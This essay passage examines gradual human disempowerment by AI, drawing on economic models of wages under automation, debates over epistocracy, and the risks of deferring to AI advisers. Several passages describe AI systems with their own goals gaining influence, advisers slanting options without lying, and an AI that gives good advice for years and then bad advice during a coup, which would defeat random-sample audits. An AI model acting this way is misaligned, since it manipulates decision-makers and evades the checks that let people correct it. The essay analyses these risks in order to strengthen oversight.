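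### Whether all humans would lose, or only most

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, argues that at least some people who lose their wages can still own the companies and data centres. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do, competition between easily copied workers may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments can tax the rest. It adds that people would remain the buyers of culture, even if AI produced most of it.

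The critic therefore expects power to concentrate among a few owners and officials. The critic guesses that all humans losing power while AI systems do what their operators want is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees. He argued in an August 2025 interview that people could lose control even if every AI followed its operator's goals.

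Competition could bring this about. Suppose one company lets its AI make every decision, while managers at a rival of the same size insist on approving each one. If the first company grows 2% a year faster as a result, it will be twice as large as its rival after 35 years. The rival's managers can either keep control of a shrinking share of the economy or copy the first company. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that only a few states and companies lead in AI, that they deal with one another repeatedly, and that truthful AI advisers would warn their leaders of what was coming. Those are reasons to think they could agree on limits, though governments with the same advantages have often failed to agree on arms control.

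In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors says he has very little idea what the companies he owns shares in are doing. A critic replies that he still profits from them, and asks how shareholders would ever lose their purchasing power. One possible way is that owners spend their money on themselves while AI systems invest in the future. In an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, cited in the discussion, AI systems with goals of their own hold 1% of the world's resources and spend all of it on long-term influence, while people spend only a tenth of theirs that way. The AI systems then get about 9% of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss that need not grow.

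The critics have the stronger argument about whether all humans would lose power, because nobody has yet described in convincing detail how the last powerful people would lose it. But their alternative is still bad for everyone else. If a few dozen people controlled the AI systems that ran the world, humanity would not be subordinate to AI, but almost everyone would have lost the ability to make their decisions prevail.

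### Comparative advantage

Some people hope that human work will stay valuable because of comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. It implies that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that the ministry's work consists of writing reports and interviewing diplomats:

| | Reports per hour | Interviews per hour | Reports given up for one interview |
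|---|---|---|---|
| AI, using one data-centre unit | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but the person gives up fewer reports to do an interview. If the person spends four hours interviewing instead of writing, they do four more interviews and write four fewer reports. The AI can then do four fewer interviews and use the 12 minutes saved to write 20 reports. The ministry ends up with the same number of interviews and 16 more reports. If the person receives three reports for each interview, they have 12 reports instead of four, and the AI's owner gains eight.

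The example shows that both sides can gain, but not that the person earns enough to live on. An interview saves the owner three minutes of computing. If an hour of computing costs $100, the owner will pay at most $5 for the interview. If the cost falls to $10, the owner will pay at most 50 cents, even though the person's comparative advantage has not changed. Whether anyone could live on 50 cents an hour would depend on how far food and housing prices had fallen. AI may make both cheaper to produce, but data centres and robot factories would also compete with people for land and energy.

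*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models a whole economy in which AI can eventually do all economically valuable work and computing power grows without limit. It distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. In this model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated. For example, if AI wrote ten times as many reports but only people did interviews, the ministry would soon have more reports than it could use, so it would do better to move some computing power into interviewing. People might keep some supplementary work, and Restrepo suggests hospitality and the arts as possible examples.

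In Restrepo's model, wages stay above zero because people save scarce computing power, but they cannot exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them. Labour's share of total income is at most

H / (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing power and H is the amount needed to replace all human work. Once Q is a thousand times H, workers receive at most about 0.1% of income. The rest goes mainly to whoever owns the computers.

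Total wages still end up at least as high as before AI. Restrepo proves this by imagining a representative group of workers sent to a zone without AI, where they could produce as much as they used to. In an efficient economy, their work must therefore be worth at least that much where they are. This counts against the idea that AI must make workers poorer, but some workers can still lose a great deal even if total wages don't fall. The proof also assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. If the zone needed land, its workers would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and because people's combined income from wages and land would still rise, although that would help landowners more than renters.

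None of this gives workers control. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but with such advanced AI "we would not be missed". People would still have economic value, but almost no bargaining power. His possible examples of bottleneck work also include decision-making, policing and national security, the jobs through which a government enforces its decisions.

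Gains from trade also depend on the stronger party being willing to trade instead of taking what it wants. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the common comparison between people facing advanced AI and ants facing people. Some argue that such an AI would still benefit from trading with people, because its time and computing power have other uses. But an enslaved physician also gave his owner time for other work, and the owner kept nearly all the gains. Workers can bargain over such gains only if they own their labour and someone enforces that right.

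### Does better judgment confer a right to rule?

People might lose their bargaining power but keep their authority, as retired voters do. The reasons for giving the public authority then matter. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* that democracies tend to decide well because a large, varied group that deliberates and then votes can see a problem in more ways than a few experts can. If good judgment is what justifies democracy, AI systems with better judgment seem to weaken the case for it.

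*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the general form of this argument, which is that political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. The philosopher David Estlund is willing to grant that some people know better, but he rejects the last premise. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

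Estlund uses "authority" to mean the moral power to obligate others by commanding them. A government that people obey only out of fear has no authority in this sense. He argues that the justification for authority must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including some mistaken ones. Even if the pope knows God's will, that would not entitle a state to coerce atheists, because they can reasonably doubt that he does. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund makes the same point about giving educated people more votes. Reasonable citizens could suspect that educated voters have biases that outweigh the benefits of their education, and that suspicion is enough to defeat the justification even if it is wrong.

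He does not think that fairness alone justifies democracy, since tossing a coin would be equally fair. Democratic decisions must also tend to be better than random ones. His model is a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. He doesn't base this on Condorcet's theorem about majority votes, because voters can share prejudices that make them worse than a coin toss. (He also overstates what the theorem implies. He thinks a majority of 1,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time is almost certain to be right, but the probability is only about 73%.)

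This makes Estlund's defence of democracy fairly robust to progress in AI. A machine that outperforms voters does not make them worse than a coin toss. The defence could be weakened if nobody could reasonably deny the machine's superiority. A long public record might establish such superiority in forecasting. But political decisions also involve conflicts of value, where no later event shows who was right, and citizens could reasonably doubt whose interests a company's AI serves. Still, if an AI system became acceptable to every reasonable point of view, Estlund's standard would favour letting it decide.

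Against Estlund, the economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much better reason to be boss than "because there are more of us", and that requiring general acceptability comes very close to assuming that democracy is right. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses the philosopher Jason Brennan, who argues that uninformed and irrational people should not have the vote. His argument requires only that incompetence can disqualify someone from power over others, not that knowledge entitles anyone to it. Brennan's argument is a more serious challenge to Estlund than Caplan's, but it doesn't imply that AI should rule. Brennan objects to incompetent voters, and someone can be a competent voter while being much worse than an AI at predicting the effects of a tax.

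An appeal to consent may not be enough to rule out government by AI. The appeal is that if people may refuse an operation that would help them, perhaps they may also refuse a government that would rule them better, however accurate its decisions. But as Estlund points out, most people never consented to the state they live under. He proposes instead that a government can bind people if it would be wrong for them to refuse consent when asked. A defender of rule by AI could likewise argue that it would be wrong to refuse a system that saved millions of lives.

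Another basis for human control is that people have a claim to a say in decisions they have to live with. Having interests at stake is not quite enough to support that claim, because young children and animals have interests too, and most people think others may decide for them. The argument also depends on the premise that competent adults are entitled to run their own lives, even badly. Many people already accept that premise, and it doesn't depend on how accurately an AI forecasts.

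### A right without the power to use it

Even if all these arguments succeed, people could still lose control. Estlund sets aside what he calls brute power and asks only who ought to have authority. A right to decide affects what happens only if enough of those who carry out decisions respect it, or if someone can force them to.

Governments have so far needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse an order they consider illegal. An official who ignores an election result needs many of them to cooperate. If AI systems did this work, the official would need only the systems to obey. People would still have the right to choose their government, but they would lose one of the main ways of enforcing it. Preserving this safeguard would require AI systems that refuse illegal orders, or enough people in these jobs to block such orders.

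A formal power can also outlast the ability to use it. British monarchs still have the formal power to refuse a law that Parliament has passed, but none has done so since 1708, and one who tried would probably lose. A parliament that approved whatever its AI proposed might end up in the same position, with members who could legally say no but no longer had the staff to govern without the AI.

### Deferring to AI advice

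The minister could follow the AI's advice on every question for ten years without losing authority, just as someone who always takes a good doctor's advice is still free to refuse it. The minister's authority depends on whether a refusal would take effect and whether the minister could tell when to refuse.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to an AI that shares people's aims could increase their effective control, because more of what they want would happen. Insisting on deciding everything themselves might then be a grave mistake. This is plausible when people know what they want and the AI is better at achieving it, but in many decisions the same person wants incompatible things. A participant in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that an AI can emphasise either the benefits of an option or its costs, and people will form different preferences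 accordingly. If a minister wants both peace and justice for war crimes, an AI that always begins with the civilian deaths will get a different decision from one that begins with the victims' testimony, even if neither says anything false.

One response is to defer to the AI on facts but not on aims. The minister could ask for the likely effects of several options, then choose between them. But the AI would still influence the choice, since it would select the options and decide which effects to mention. A second AI from a rival company, instructed to argue for the option the first one rejected, would make a slanted presentation easier to notice. It would help less if both systems had the same slant.

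The minister also needs a way to check the advice. Where outcomes become known, a record of forecasts is enough to show whether the AI is still accurate. Otherwise, people can examine a random sample of decisions in detail. If 1% of the advice is seriously bad and reviewers always recognise bad advice when they study it, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one case in a sample of 300 decisions. If they recognise it only half the time, they need about 600 decisions for the same chance, and if only one time in ten, about 3,000.

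So reviewers who are much less capable than the AI can still discover that something is wrong, as long as failures are reasonably common and the reviewers can sometimes recognise them. Random checks offer much less protection if the AI gives good advice for years and bad advice once, on the day of a coup. Before making an irreversible decision, the minister would need people who could examine the case independently, and enough time for them to do so.

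These reviewers might lower the average accuracy of the ministry's forecasts if they could overrule the AI whenever they disagreed. The ministry could instead let them delay a decision and demand a second opinion, which does less harm when they are wrong. Comparing Brier scores would not capture their value, because they matter mostly in rare failures, which may not occur in a season of ordinary questions. The ministry would therefore have reason to keep training forecasters after they had stopped improving its forecasts, particularly if reliance on AI was eroding people's knowledge elsewhere. It would also need to practise working without the AI from time to time, so that it could still function if the minister refused to follow the AI.
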